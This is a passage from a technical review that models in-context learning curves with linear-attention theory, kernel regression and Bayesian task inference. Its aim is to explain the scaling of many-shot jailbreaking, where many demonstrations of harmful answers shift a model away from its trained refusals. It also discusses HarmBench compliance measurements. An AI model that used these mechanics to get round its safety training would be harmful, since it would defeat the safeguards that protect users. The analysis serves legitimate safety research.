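A floor can also hide the exponent. For the layer trained at n = d, the slope of a log-log plot of the error is −0.5 at n = d, −0.25 at n = 3d and −0.1 at n = 9d. Fitting a power law without a floor would give a small exponent that shrinks as n grows, although the true value is 1 throughout.

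Language models train on many context lengths at once, because they make a prediction at every position in a text. If a linear layer trains on a mixture of lengths, the best γ is the one for their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the short ones. A layer trained equally on every length from 1 to 1,000 learns the step size that is best for about 134 examples. Its floor is therefore higher than one would expect from its longest training contexts.

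These predictions also depend on the layer dividing by the actual number of examples. If it divided by the training length instead, the step would grow with the prompt and eventually overshoot. A layer trained at n = d would then have an error of 14.5 at n = 9d. Dividing by the actual number better matches a language model, because softmax attention weights always sum to one.

Full transformers probably do not have the same floor. Garg and colleagues' transformer achieved its low errors at both context lengths with a single set of weights, which a layer with one fixed step size could not do. A deeper, nonlinear network can apparently adjust its computation to the number of examples, at least for lengths like those it was trained on. Many-shot prompts may be much longer than any run of demonstrations in a model's training data, and experiments within the training range provide little evidence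 about that case.

### Memorising tasks or learning to solve them

So far, every training context has used a new w. A real training set contains a limited number of tasks, so a network could do well on it by memorising them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested when this happens. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers, mostly with eight layers, on regression problems with d = 8 and up to 16 noisy examples per context. Each training context used one of M fixed weight vectors. The researchers varied M and tested the networks on both those tasks and new ones.

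They compared its predictions with those of two ideal methods. The first, a perfect memoriser, stores all M vectors and averages them, giving most weight to those that best fit the examples in the context. No method can do better on the training tasks. The second, ridge regression, uses none of the vectors and is the best method for new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, and with 2^15 (32,768) it did about as well as ridge regression even on new tasks. This is surprising because the memoriser, though much worse on new tasks, still had a slightly lower training loss.

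To locate the change more precisely, Raventós and colleagues kept M fixed and gave the network more training contexts per task. The extra training made the network more like the memoriser below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. In a smaller transformer with four layers, the threshold was between 2^11 and 2^12. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. The threshold roughly doubled each time they doubled d, from about 2^14 at d = 8 to 2^16 at d = 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space of possible weight vectors grows exponentially with d.

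Lu and colleagues try to explain these findings with the linear layer. They measure task diversity as κ, the number of distinct training tasks divided by d, and compare the error on new tasks with the error on training tasks. A large gap means the layer has specialised in the tasks it has seen. In the limit of long contexts and plentiful training data, with no noise, the gap is 1 − κ when κ is below 1, and zero when κ is above 1.

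This happens because, with fewer tasks than dimensions, the training vectors span only some of the directions in which w could point. Γ learns to pass on those directions and suppress the rest, so a new w loses on average a fraction 1 − κ of its squared length. With at least d tasks, the training vectors span every direction. At finite context lengths the change is gradual, and for large κ the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ. A perfect memoriser would need a number of tasks exponential in d to achieve the same.

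The theory reproduces the change from memorising to generalising and the linear growth of the required number of tasks with d, but not the number itself. At d = 8, κ = 1 means 8 tasks, while the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is more than 16,000, or about 2,000 per dimension. Much of the discrepancy may come from the two studies defining the transition differently, since the transformer began to outperform the memoriser on new tasks at a few hundred tasks or fewer, well below the threshold. The mechanisms also differ. A linear layer with few tasks learns which directions matter, but it cannot store 64 separate vectors and choose among them, as the transformer apparently did. This difference is relevant to how context competes with a trained default, because a default is more like a stored answer than a missing direction.

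Error on a new task depends on how closely the task resembles the training tasks, as well as on how many training tasks there were. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extend the calculation to any mismatch between training and test tasks. They derive a measure of alignment that predicts the error in both the linear model and nonlinear transformers. Depending on the alignment, more diverse training tasks can help or harm. A network tested on a narrow family of tasks may do better if it has specialised in that family.

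### How much training data the layer needs

Lu and colleagues study a limit in which the number of examples per context and the number of distinct tasks grow in proportion to d, while the number of training contexts grows in proportion to d². It takes about d examples to determine w, about d tasks to cover all the directions, and about d² training contexts to determine the d² entries of Γ. In the isotropic case, Wu and colleagues' bound on the excess error after T training contexts is roughly d²/T, which agrees with the d² scaling for training contexts.

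The requirement of d² contexts depends on how many predictions per context are included in the training loss. In both of these analyses, only one is. Bordelon and colleagues include about d predictions per context and find that about d contexts are then enough. Their setup is closer to language-model training, where every token contributes to the loss.

More training data can increase the error. Let τ be the number of training contexts divided by d². When τ is below 1, the layer has more adjustable entries than there are training contexts, so it can fit all of them exactly, including their noise. Just below τ = 1 it can barely do this, and fitting the noise requires extreme values of Γ. With unlimited context length and task diversity, and almost no regularisation (a penalty that keeps Γ small), Lu and colleagues' formula for the error is 1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) below the threshold and ρτ/(τ −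 1) above it. If ρ is 0.01, the error is 0.52 at τ = 0.5, 0.20 at 0.9 and 1.01 at 0.99, then 0.11 at 1.1 and 0.02 at 2. This fall, rise and second fall is called double descent. Stronger regularisation flattens the peak. Lu and colleagues do not expect the effect in models that rarely see the same data twice during training, as is the case for most large language models.

The formula matters here mainly because it gives the error with an unlimited number of examples. It shows that a longer prompt cannot make up for too little training to learn a good Γ, so the error can have a floor for this reason as well as from a step size suited to shorter contexts.

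Lu and colleagues also found that the error can rise as contexts get longer. For some combinations of noise and task diversity, it is lowest at a finite length. With fewer than d tasks, plentiful training data and almost no regularisation, the error on new tasks grows without bound. This is partly an artefact of the order of the limits, because the error stays finite if the context length goes to infinity before the regularisation goes to zero. But simulations with very weak regularisation do follow the growing curve, so the effect is real in that setting.

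The rising curves compare networks that trained at different context lengths, so they do not predict that too many shots can make an attack less successful. For any single network of this kind the error is K + C/n, and since C cannot be negative, a longer prompt never increases it on average. Kim and colleagues found that the success of an attack often peaked early and then declined as the prompt grew; this decline must have some other cause.

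### Checks with softmax attention

Lu and colleagues tested whether these results carry over to more realistic networks by training several on the same regression problems: a linear-attention layer with all its weights free to change, a layer of softmax attention, and networks of two and three blocks, each block combining softmax attention with a small feed-forward network. All of them showed double descent. The theory predicts that the number of training contexts at the peak grows as d². The fitted exponents were 1.87 for linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for the networks with two and three blocks. The two-block network also changed from memorising to generalising as κ increased, though it needed somewhat fewer tasks than the theory predicts.

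These results support the predictions about training data and task diversity. They do not test the prediction about context length, which matters most for many-shot jailbreaking, because the number of examples per context was always equal to d. Lu and colleagues confirmed their curves of error against context length only in simulations of the simplified linear layer.

Softmax and linear attention should agree on long prompts if the inputs are Gaussian, because softmax's exponential weighting then shifts the average input by an amount that is linear in the new input. With unlimited examples, the softmax average of the outputs is therefore a linear function of the new input, just as in linear attention. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this kind of equivalence to compare a softmax layer trained on long but finite prompts with a linear layer trained on infinitely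 long ones.

An equivalence in the limit does not determine the exponent, which depends on how the error behaves before the limit is reached. The argument that the exponent must be 1 relies on every example having equal weight in the average. Softmax can put most of the weight on the few examples that most resemble the new input, in which case the effective number of examples need not grow in proportion to n.

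## Exact results for deeper models and power-law data

A single linear layer always gives an exponent of 1, because its prediction is an average with one term per example. Bordelon and colleagues get other exponents by stacking several layers, so that later layers can correct earlier ones, and by using inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. With enough layers, the exponent depends on the data, and one can calculate it without first measuring a curve.

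### Layers as steps of gradient descent

Each layer of the deep model does two jobs. It adds to the running prediction for the new input, and it subtracts from every example's y the part that the current estimate of w already explains. The next layer works only on what is left. The result is that L layers with identical weights carry out L steps of gradient descent on the examples. Without noise, the part of w still missing after L layers is

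(I − ΓS)^L w,

where I is the identity matrix, Γ is the trained matrix and S is the sample covariance of the inputs in the context. If Γ is a number γ times the identity, each layer multiplies the remaining error in a direction with sample variance λ by 1 − γλ. The powers of S multiply examples together, so the prediction is no longer a simple average and the argument for an exponent of 1 fails.

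With isotropic inputs and the best step size for each context length, the error at n = d is 0.5 for one layer and 0.375 for two. With unlimited layers, the error falls linearly as 1 − n/d, reaches zero at n = d and stays there, so it does not follow a power law. For a fixed number of layers L, the formula does give a power law in long contexts, with error proportional to (d/n)^L.

Exponents of 2 or more appear here only because the step size changes with the context length. If γ stays at 0.5, the best value for n = d, the error with an unlimited prompt is 0.25 after one layer, 0.0625 after two and about 0.001 after five. Extra layers lower this floor, but the error again approaches it as 1/n at any depth. On prompts with fewer than d examples, some sample variances are so large that every layer overshoots, and adding layers eventually increases the error.

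### Source and capacity conditions

To describe uneven inputs, number the directions of input space k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in decreasing order of variance. Theorists usually assume two power laws. The capacity condition is that the variance of the inputs along direction k falls as

λ_k ∝ k^(−ν).

A large ν means that a few directions contain most of the variation. The source condition concerns the outputs. If ω_k is the average squared size of w along direction k, that direction contributes λ_k ω_k to the variance of y. The condition is that the signal left beyond direction k falls as

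Σ_{j>k} λ_j ω_j ∝ k^(−νβ).

A large β means the outputs depend mostly on the directions in which the inputs vary most. If νβ = 1, the first 10 directions leave about a tenth of the signal unexplained, and the first 100 leave about a hundredth.

When a network with unlimited layers receives a prompt of n noiseless examples, the examples can determine w in at most n directions, roughly those with the most variance. The error is the signal in the remaining directions, so it falls as n^(−νβ).

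The calculation behind this intuition uses a cut-off r, which solves

n = Σ_k λ_k/(λ_k + r).

Each term is close to 1 when λ_k is far above r and close to 0 when it is far below, so the sum roughly counts the directions with variance above the cut-off r. For the count to equal n, r must be about n^(−ν), the variance of the nth direction. The error weights each direction's signal, λ_k ω_k, by r²/(λ_k + r)². This weight is nearly zero for directions far above the cut-off and nearly one for those far below it, so the error comes mainly from the signal in directions beyond the nth.

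The number of examples needed to halve the error depends strongly on νβ. It doubles when νβ = 1, quadruples when νβ = 0.5, and grows by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, when νβ = 0.1. In the last case, a prompt that starts with 10 examples would need about 10,000.

With enough layers, one network with fixed weights can produce the exponent νβ across context lengths, because gradient descent reaches the same solution with any step size small enough to be stable. The isotropic exponents above require a different network for each context length. This makes the νβ result a better candidate for explaining a many-shot curve than the one-layer law. The exponent also comes from a property of the data that an experimenter could change. However, the power law holds only while n is much smaller than d, because d noise-free examples would determine w completely.

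### Noise and the limits of the exponent

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, analyse the same exponents more fully for ordinary regression. Kernel regression is linear regression on a large, possibly infinite, set of transformed inputs. Without noise, they find an exponent of νβ when β is at most 2. For larger β, the exponent stays at 2ν, however concentrated the signal is in the leading directions.

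Noise in the outputs lowers the exponent. With the best possible regularisation, the error above the noise level eventually falls with an exponent of νβ/(1 + νβ), again for β up to 2. This exponent is 0.5 when νβ is 1 and is always below 1. Without regularisation, this excess error levels off.

The change to the lower exponent starts roughly where the noise-free error would have dropped to the noise variance. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a signal variance of 1, this happens at about 100 examples for νβ = 1, but not until about 10^20 for νβ = 0.1. For steep curves, the same data can therefore show two exponents in succession, and a fit across the change would give a value in between. Cui and colleagues saw such a change in both real data sets and simulations.

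A deep linear-attention network should behave similarly if it regularises well, since stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as penalising large weights. Bordelon and colleagues find that noise makes the best step size smaller, but they don't derive an exponent for power-law data with noise.

### Why a fixed covariance makes the network brittle

Bordelon and colleagues also study inputs whose covariance is uneven but identical in every training context. Γ can then store the inverse of that covariance, as in the one-layer model. With unlimited examples, a single layer removes all the error, so more layers don't help. In the simulations, deep networks did not outperform shallow ones even after very long training.

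Like the single layer, deeper networks with this solution fail when the covariance changes, and depth can make the failure worse. Suppose that in some direction the inputs have b times the variance they had in training. Each layer then multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − b, so the squared error after L layers is (1 − b)^(2L) times its starting value. Doubling every input makes b = 4, which multiplies the squared error by 9 with one layer and by 6,561 with four. Depth helps when b is between 0 and 2. With b = 0.5, the squared error falls to 0.25 times its starting value after one layer and 0.004 times after four.

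Bordelon and colleagues tested this by gradually rotating the covariance away from its orientation in training, and the error rose with the angle at every depth. Rotation raises the error so much because it can put large input variance in directions where the training variance was small, which is where Γ is large. A longer prompt cannot remove this error, since the formula already assumes unlimited examples.

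### The law with four terms

Bordelon and colleagues rotate the covariance at random in every context so that the network can't memorise it. The variances stay the same, but their directions change. No fixed matrix can undo an unknown rotation, so training leads to Γ = γI, which is plain gradient descent with one step size for all directions.

Plain gradient descent works for any orientation, but it is slow. A step size above 2/λ_1 overshoots in the direction of greatest variance, and smaller steps make little progress in directions where the inputs hardly vary. With γ close to 1/λ_1, L layers learn the directions whose variance exceeds about λ_1/L. There are about L^(1/ν) of these, and the signal in the remaining directions is proportional to L^(−β). When ν is 2, for example, 100 layers learn only about 10 directions, even with an unlimited prompt.

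In this setting, the error on power-law data is approximately

c_t t^(−β/(2+β)) + c_N N^(−νβ) + c_L L^(−β) + c_n n^(−νβ).

Here t is training time, L is depth, n is the number of examples and N is the width, the number of features of each input that the network can use. (In the double scaling law for many-shot data, N was the number of parameters.) Width has the same exponent as context length because N features give access to about N directions, just as n examples give access to about n. The training-time term arises because γ grows more slowly as training goes on, so the network takes a long time to reach the weakest directions.

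Bordelon and colleagues derive each power law by assuming the other three resources are unlimited, so the sum of the terms is only an approximation when two or more are similar in size. The derivation also assumes linear attention, noiseless outputs and new training contexts at every step.

Training the attention matrices separately, instead of as a single Γ, changes the exponent for training time to 5β/(5β + 2) but leaves the exponent for depth at β. For β = 0.5, the training-time exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.56.

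A measured context exponent does not determine ν and β individually. For example, ν = 2 and β = 0.5 give νβ = 1, and so do ν = 1.25 and β = 0.8. The depth exponents would be 0.5 and 0.8, so measuring the error at several depths could distinguish the two cases.

### How limited size creates a floor

The terms for width, depth and training time do not contain n, so they set a floor that lengthening the prompt alone cannot lower. The table shows the case ν = 2 and β = 0.5, with unlimited width and training and all constants set to 1 for illustration.

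| Examples | Unlimited layers | 10,000 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.101 |

The context and depth terms are equal when n is about L^(1/ν), which is 10 examples for the network with 100 layers. Beyond that point, more examples help very little. Limited width has the same effect once n reaches about N. Increasing only width or only depth soon stops helping, because the other still limits performance. To get the most from a given amount of computation, depth should grow as N^ν, so with ν = 2 a network twice as wide should be four times as deep.

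In this theory, model size changes the floor but not the exponent, as in the double scaling law that Anil and colleagues fitted to two benchmarks. But fitting a power law without a floor to the first two rows would give exponents of 1 for unlimited layers, 0.74 for 10,000 layers and 0.26 for 100. Larger networks would seem to have larger exponents, even though the context exponent is 1 in every column. A finding that exponents grow with model size therefore does not rule out this theory unless the fit includes a floor.

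### Examples that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume that the examples in a prompt are independent draws. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, drop this assumption for a single linear layer with isotropic inputs. In their model, the input at one position correlates with the inputs at nearby positions. Such a prompt works like a shorter prompt of independent examples, with an effective length of

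n_eff = n (1 + ρ)/(R + ρ),

where ρ is the noise variance. R measures redundancy: for each example, add up its squared correlations with all the examples in the prompt, including itself, and average the totals. Independent examples have R = 1, and then n_eff equals n.

The experiments used prompts of 128 examples in 32 dimensions, with ρ = 0.01. If correlations fade by a factor of e every five positions, R is about 5, and the 128 examples are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. This reduction is smaller when the outputs are noisier, because the noise in each example is independent even when the inputs are correlated. The formula also approximated networks with softmax attention well.

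If R stays the same as the prompt grows, the curve shifts to the right on a logarithmic axis, which raises the intercept but does not change the exponent. The exponent can change only if longer prompts are also more redundant. For example, if R grew in proportion to the square root of n, the effective length would also grow as the square root of n, and the apparent exponent would halve. If correlations extended over a fixed fraction of the prompt, the effective length would stop growing and the error would level off.

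Letey and colleagues derive the formula for constant R, so these last two cases are extrapolations. They find that when correlations extend over a fixed fraction of the prompt, a key quantity in the calculation still varies randomly between prompts, even in very high dimensions, so their method no longer predicts a definite error.

The error is lower if the new input also correlates with the examples before it, because the most recent examples are then especially informative about that input. The benefit was modest with linear attention and much larger with softmax attention, which can give extra weight to the most relevant examples.

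### Chain-of-thought in the same model

Language models often write out intermediate reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before answering. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) models this with a single linear-attention layer that predicts w instead of y. The layer computes an estimate of w from the examples and appends it to the prompt. It then uses the examples and that estimate to compute a better one. The layer is trained on one such step and repeats it only at test time.

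Mathematically, s repetitions act like s identical layers. With isotropic inputs, unlimited training tasks and contexts much longer than d, the error after many steps is roughly proportional to

s^(−3/2) (4d/n)^s.

The context exponent is therefore the number of reasoning steps. Doubling the number of examples halves the error after one step and divides it by eight after three. Like the isotropic exponents for depth, this exponent comes from comparing networks that were each trained at the context length used to test them. A network with fixed weights and a slightly wrong step size would eventually return to an exponent of 1.

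If n is below d, more reasoning steps cannot make up for the missing examples, and the error approaches 1 − n/d even with unlimited training tasks. With too few training tasks, the learned update contains errors that repetition amplifies, so the estimate improves for some steps and then gets worse. Takanami and Pehlevan call this overthinking. When training has no noise, avoiding it takes more than 3.5 training tasks per dimension at n = 2d and about 1.6 at n = 4d. This requirement grows without limit as n approaches d. Training and testing a network on more examples can therefore make it worse after many steps, if the extra examples bring n closer to d.

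Experiments with softmax attention, in 50 dimensions and with up to 20 steps, showed the same three patterns: steady improvement, levelling off and overthinking. More examples again made the error fall faster with each step. But the improvement was more gradual than the theory predicts, perhaps because the softmax weights sum to one and so limit the size of each update. The experiments therefore support the theory's qualitative predictions more than its exponent.

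### What softmax attention changes

Bordelon and colleagues also trained softmax networks, with and without the feed-forward blocks of a standard transformer. Deeper networks had lower errors, as the theory predicts. These experiments did not vary the context length, so they do not test the exponent νβ. Even for linear attention, the published simulations on power-law data cover training time, width and depth but not the context term.

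There is also reason to doubt that softmax networks would inherit these exponents. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared linear and softmax attention on inputs with randomly rotated covariances and an idealised, unlimited context, where some example lies arbitrarily close to the new input. Linear attention needed many layers, and its exponent for depth depended on the data, in line with Bordelon and colleagues. A single softmax layer solved the task for every data distribution tested by putting almost all its attention on the closest example and copying its label.

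Peng and colleagues then made the task harder by asking for the average label of the two most similar examples. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the error above the floor fell roughly as 1/L, whatever the data exponents. It fell this way because each layer produces its own estimate of the answer and the network averages them. Averaging partly cancels the errors that differ between layers, and the errors common to all layers form the floor.

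Copying from similar examples would also make the error depend on the likely distance to the nearest example instead of the number of directions that n examples can determine. With isotropic inputs, that squared distance shrinks roughly as n^(−2/d), so the exponent would be about 0.1 in 20 dimensions, regardless of β. A small exponent could therefore come from uneven data, as Bordelon and colleagues propose, or from a search for similar examples in many dimensions. Peng and colleagues do not test this, because their context is unlimited.

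Linear and softmax attention also differ on nonlinear tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2026) reports that, when the hidden rule was a polynomial of degree 4, a linear transformer began with errors similar to those of a softmax transformer but seemed to improve more slowly with more examples or layers. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, still lists as an open question how in-context learning scales with model size, context length and the number of examples.

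## Accounts from averaging and Bayesian inference

The regression theories predict the squared error of a numerical prediction. Other researchers have derived curves for the probability of an answer directly, starting either from the way attention averages over demonstrations or from Bayes' theorem. Averaging gives a power law with an exponent of 1. Bayes' theorem gives an exponential curve in the simplest case, but it can give power laws with many exponents, depending on how much remains to be learned after the demonstrations.

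### An attention head that averages

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues describe a toy model with three stages. The early layers compress each demonstration into a vector at its last token. A single attention head then attends equally to all of these tokens and passes the average of their vectors to the final question. The later layers produce an answer, and their only information about the demonstrations is this average. The toy model simplifies the results of earlier experiments, in which researchers used about ten demonstrations and found vectors inside language models that seemed to represent the task.

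Let v_i be the vector from demonstration i. After n independent demonstrations, the head's output is

h_n = (1/n) Σ v_i.

As n grows, h_n approaches the mean vector v. By the central limit theorem, the remaining difference is roughly Gaussian, with covariance V/n, where V is the covariance of a single v_i.

Now let f(h) be the probability of the unwanted answer when the head's output is h, and expand f around v. The first-order term averages to zero because the random differences do. The second-order term does not:

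E[f(h_n)] ≈ f(v) + (1/2n) tr(HV).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at v, and tr(HV) is the sum of the diagonal entries of HV. (The paper omits the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the exponent.) The gap between the success rate and its limit therefore shrinks as 1/n. The same is true of the NLL if the limiting probability isn't zero, because a small change in a probability then produces a proportional change in its logarithm.

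Averaging out the differences between demonstrations cannot by itself explain a successful attack, which takes a model from almost never giving an answer to almost always giving it. For a yes/no answer, suppose the demonstrations push the log-odds of the unwanted answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the alternative's) to 2 on average, with a variance of 4 per demonstration. The limiting probability is 0.88, and the average probability is already about 0.865 after 10 demonstrations. If the demonstrations push the log-odds to −2 instead, the curvature changes sign, and adding demonstrations makes the unwanted answer slightly less likely.

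Anil and colleagues also describe a second source of change. Attention weights sum to one, and some of the weight goes to a marker at the start of the text. If the marker's attention score is higher than each demonstration's by s, the marker gets e^s times the weight of one demonstration. Its share of the total is

e^s/(n + e^s) = 1/(1 + n/n_c), with n_c = e^s.

With s = 3, the marker gets about as much weight as 20 demonstrations. As n grows, the marker's share of the weight falls as 1/n, and the head's output moves from the marker's vector towards v at the same rate.

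The marker's share is a bounded power law with an exponent of 1, but the NLL need not look like one. Suppose the marker's vector alone gives log-odds of −10, the demonstrations alone give 5, the log-odds change linearly with the marker's share, and n_c is 20. The NLL is then 10 with no demonstrations, 5.0 after 10, 0.69 after 40, 0.079 after 100 and 0.014 after 400, with a floor of 0.007. Between 40 and 100 demonstrations, the apparent exponent is about 2.4. The exponent of 1 describes only the last part of the NLL's approach to its floor, and an experiment might never reach that part.

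Arora and colleagues argue that the averaging model can't be the real mechanism because it predicts only a plain power law, while formulas that level off at both ends fit real models better. But the version with a start marker does level off at zero shots, and the differences in fit are small. A more serious problem is the lack of direct evidence. Anil and colleagues left for future work the question of whether an attention head like this produces the effect of many-shot prompts.

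### Bayes' theorem with two tasks

Arora and colleagues assume that a model has learned many tasks in pretraining and uses the prompt as evidence about which one applies. The task prior ρ is the probability the model assigns to a task before seeing any examples. The likelihood is the probability of an example under that task. With each new example, Bayes' theorem multiplies each task's probability by the likelihood and rescales the results to sum to one. The predicted probability of the next example is the average of its likelihoods under all the tasks, weighted by these updated probabilities.

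For many-shot jailbreaking, two tasks are enough. The unwanted behaviour has prior ρ₊ and gives each demonstrated answer the probability P₊. The trained default has prior ρ₋ and gives the same answer a much lower probability P₋. Examples can contain more or less information than a single update, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by a fitted efficiency coefficient, η. After n demonstrations, the odds in favour of the unwanted behaviour are

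(ρ₊/ρ₋) (P₊/P₋)^(ηn),

and the probability of the unwanted answer is

P₊ − (P₊ − P₋)/(1 + odds).

This probability approaches P₊, so the NLL has a floor of −log P₊. The gap between the NLL and this floor shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, n, because n appears in the exponent of the odds.

For example, let P₊ = 0.99, P₋ = 0.01, η = 0.05 and the prior odds be 1 to 10,000. Every 20 demonstrations multiply the odds by 99, so the two tasks become about equally likely after 40. The NLL is about 0.01 above its floor at 60 shots and about 0.0001 above it at 80. A power law with an exponent of 1 would reduce the gap by only a quarter between 60 and 80 shots.

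A lower prior for the unwanted behaviour delays this curve without changing its rate. Arora and colleagues use the law to ask whether post-training changes anything besides this prior.

The fitted efficiencies are surprisingly low. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, η was 0.035 on HarmBench's harmful requests and between 0.026 and 0.067 on three personality tests, so each demonstration counted for about 3 to 7 percent of the update that the law would otherwise prescribe. These figures are rough, because the data determine the exponential rate, η log(P₊/P₋), better than they determine η alone. Still, an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the fitted likelihoods would update much faster than this model did.

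The derivation also assumes all demonstrations in a prompt are identical, but real demonstrations differ in how strongly they favour one task over the other. The law therefore describes a kind of average prompt, as do the competing power laws.

### How well the Bayesian law fits

Arora and colleagues tested the law on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The six datasets were a true/false test of common sense (CREAK), a multiple-choice logic test (LogiQA), three personality tests, and their own many-shot version of HarmBench. On HarmBench, they measured the probability of a fixed opening phrase that signals compliance. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors in probability, divided by the average probability. The third and fifth columns are averages calculated from the paper's detailed results.

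| Formula | Real models, all datasets | Real models, without HarmBench | Synthetic data, predicted from first 5% | Synthetic data, predicted from first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.114 | 0.057 |
| Logistic | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.081 | 0.061 |
| Power law | 0.168 | 0.070 | 0.062 | 0.042 |

Most of the differences on real models are not statistically significant. The Bayesian law's small advantage over the power law comes entirely from Gemma 7B on HarmBench, where its error is 0.42 and the power law's is 0.63. All four formulas fit HarmBench, the most safety-relevant dataset, poorly, with errors from 0.19 to more than 1. They all fit the personality tests much better.

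The last two columns show how well each formula extrapolates. The researchers trained small GPT-2-style networks on artificial sequences from five random processes, fitted each formula to the start of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law did best when fitted to the first 5% of the curve, but with 10% the plain power law was slightly ahead on average. The result also depends on how the Bayesian law is simplified to have fewer constants. With the first 5%, a different simplification had an error of 0.060, and the unsimplified law had an error of 0.182.

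One result does favour the Bayesian interpretation. The fitted priors were roughly equal, which matches the training data, where the five processes were equally common. The constants of a power law have no such independent meaning to check.

Comparisons of this kind also have little power to distinguish an exponential from a power law. The two differ most when the unwanted answer is already very likely, where the difference in probability is tiny. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 1%, while the corresponding NLLs differ by a factor of 10. An exponential and a power law could therefore have similar errors in the table but look very different on a log-log plot of NLL. Arora and colleagues conclude only that Bayesian inference is compatible with how the models behave, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

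### Adding up exponentials

If every prompt follows an exponential curve, the average over prompts can still follow a power law. Suppose that the gap above the floor shrinks as e^(−rn), with a different rate r for each prompt, and that the rates follow a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to r^(α−1) e^(−n_c r). The average gap is then exactly

(1 + n/n_c)^(−α).

This is the bounded power law that Anil and colleagues fitted. Here α describes how common very slow prompts are. A smaller α means more of them and a flatter curve.

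With α = 1 and n_c = 10, for example, the average rate is 0.1. After 100 shots, the gap for a prompt with this rate has fallen to e^(−10), or about 0.00005, of its starting value. But the average gap over all prompts is still 0.09 of its starting value, and nearly all of it comes from prompts that learn at around a tenth of the average rate or slower. Differences in the prior would generally not have this effect, because they mostly change when each exponential starts to fall, not how fast it falls.

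This explanation predicts that the curves for individual prompts are exponential, which is easy to test. Published many-shot curves are averages, so they can't show whether the prediction is right.

Different rates can also occur within a single prompt. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that simply memorises the label of every item it sees and fails on new items. If item i appears with probability θ_i, the chance of an error after n examples is

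Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n.

Each term decays exponentially, and the terms for rare items decay most slowly. With m equally common items, the error falls as e^(−n/m). If the frequency of the i-th most common item falls as i^(−s), as word frequencies in natural text roughly do, the error falls as a power law with exponent (s − 1)/s. The exponent is 0.5 for s = 2 and 0.09 for s = 1.1. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) similarly concludes that, for learning in general, uniform environments give exponentials and environments with many rare situations give power laws.

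Something similar could happen in a many-shot prompt, where common features of the unwanted behaviour appear in the first few demonstrations and rarer ones, such as how to handle an unusual topic, appear only after many shots. The exponent would then depend on how varied the behaviour is, which an experimenter could control. The regression exponent νβ arises in much the same way, from directions in which the inputs vary less and less.

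### Learning a quantity instead of choosing a task

The two-task law is exponential because there is nothing left to learn once the evidence has ruled out the trained default. Bayesian inference gives a slower curve when the task includes an unknown quantity. Suppose this quantity is how often the assistant in the prompt gives the unwanted answer, and the model starts with a uniform prior over frequencies from 0 to 1. After n demonstrations, all with the unwanted answer, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next answer will also be unwanted. For large n the NLL is about 1/n, because frequencies slightly below 1 remain plausible even after many demonstrations.

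The general rule for d unknown parameters is an excess NLL of about

d/(2n).

*Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) derives the formula from the total loss in predicting a whole sequence. After n examples, the data determine each parameter to within a margin proportional to 1/√n. Specifying a number that precisely takes about ½ log n units of information, so the total for d parameters is (d/2) log n. Going from n to n + 1 examples increases this total by about d/(2n), which is the extra loss on the next example. The formula holds for smooth, well-behaved models once n is much larger than d. It does not cover the unknown-frequency example, where the true value of 1 lies at the edge of the allowed range. There the coefficient is 1 instead of ½, but the exponent is the same.

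Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) note in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* that in linear regression with noise of variance 1 and almost no prior knowledge of w, the smallest possible squared error is d/(n − d − 1) once n exceeds d + 1. For d = 5, the error is 0.25 after 26 examples and 0.05 after 106. At this noise variance, a small squared error adds about half its value to the NLL, so the excess NLL again approaches d/(2n).

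Neural networks are not well-behaved in this sense, because many different settings of their weights give identical predictions. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) explains that the excess is then λ/n, which still has an exponent of 1. The coefficient λ depends on the model and can be smaller than d/2.

Exponents below 1 can arise if no finite number of parameters can describe the possible rules. The total information can then grow as a power of n, say n^μ with μ below 1, instead of logarithmically, and the excess loss on the next example falls with an exponent of 1 − μ. Hutter suspects that any explanation of such exponents must assume data of unlimited complexity, because models with finitely many parameters give only ½ or 1, depending on how one measures the error.

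A single prompt can involve both kinds of learning. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes transformers trained on a mixture of task families. After a few examples, they predicted almost as well as an ideal Bayesian method that already knew the family, and further examples then improved their predictions within that family. In a many-shot prompt, a model might similarly switch quickly to the unwanted behaviour and then slowly get better at predicting its details. A low prior on that behaviour would add a flat stretch at the start of the curve. Fitting one power law to all three parts would give an exponent with no clear meaning.

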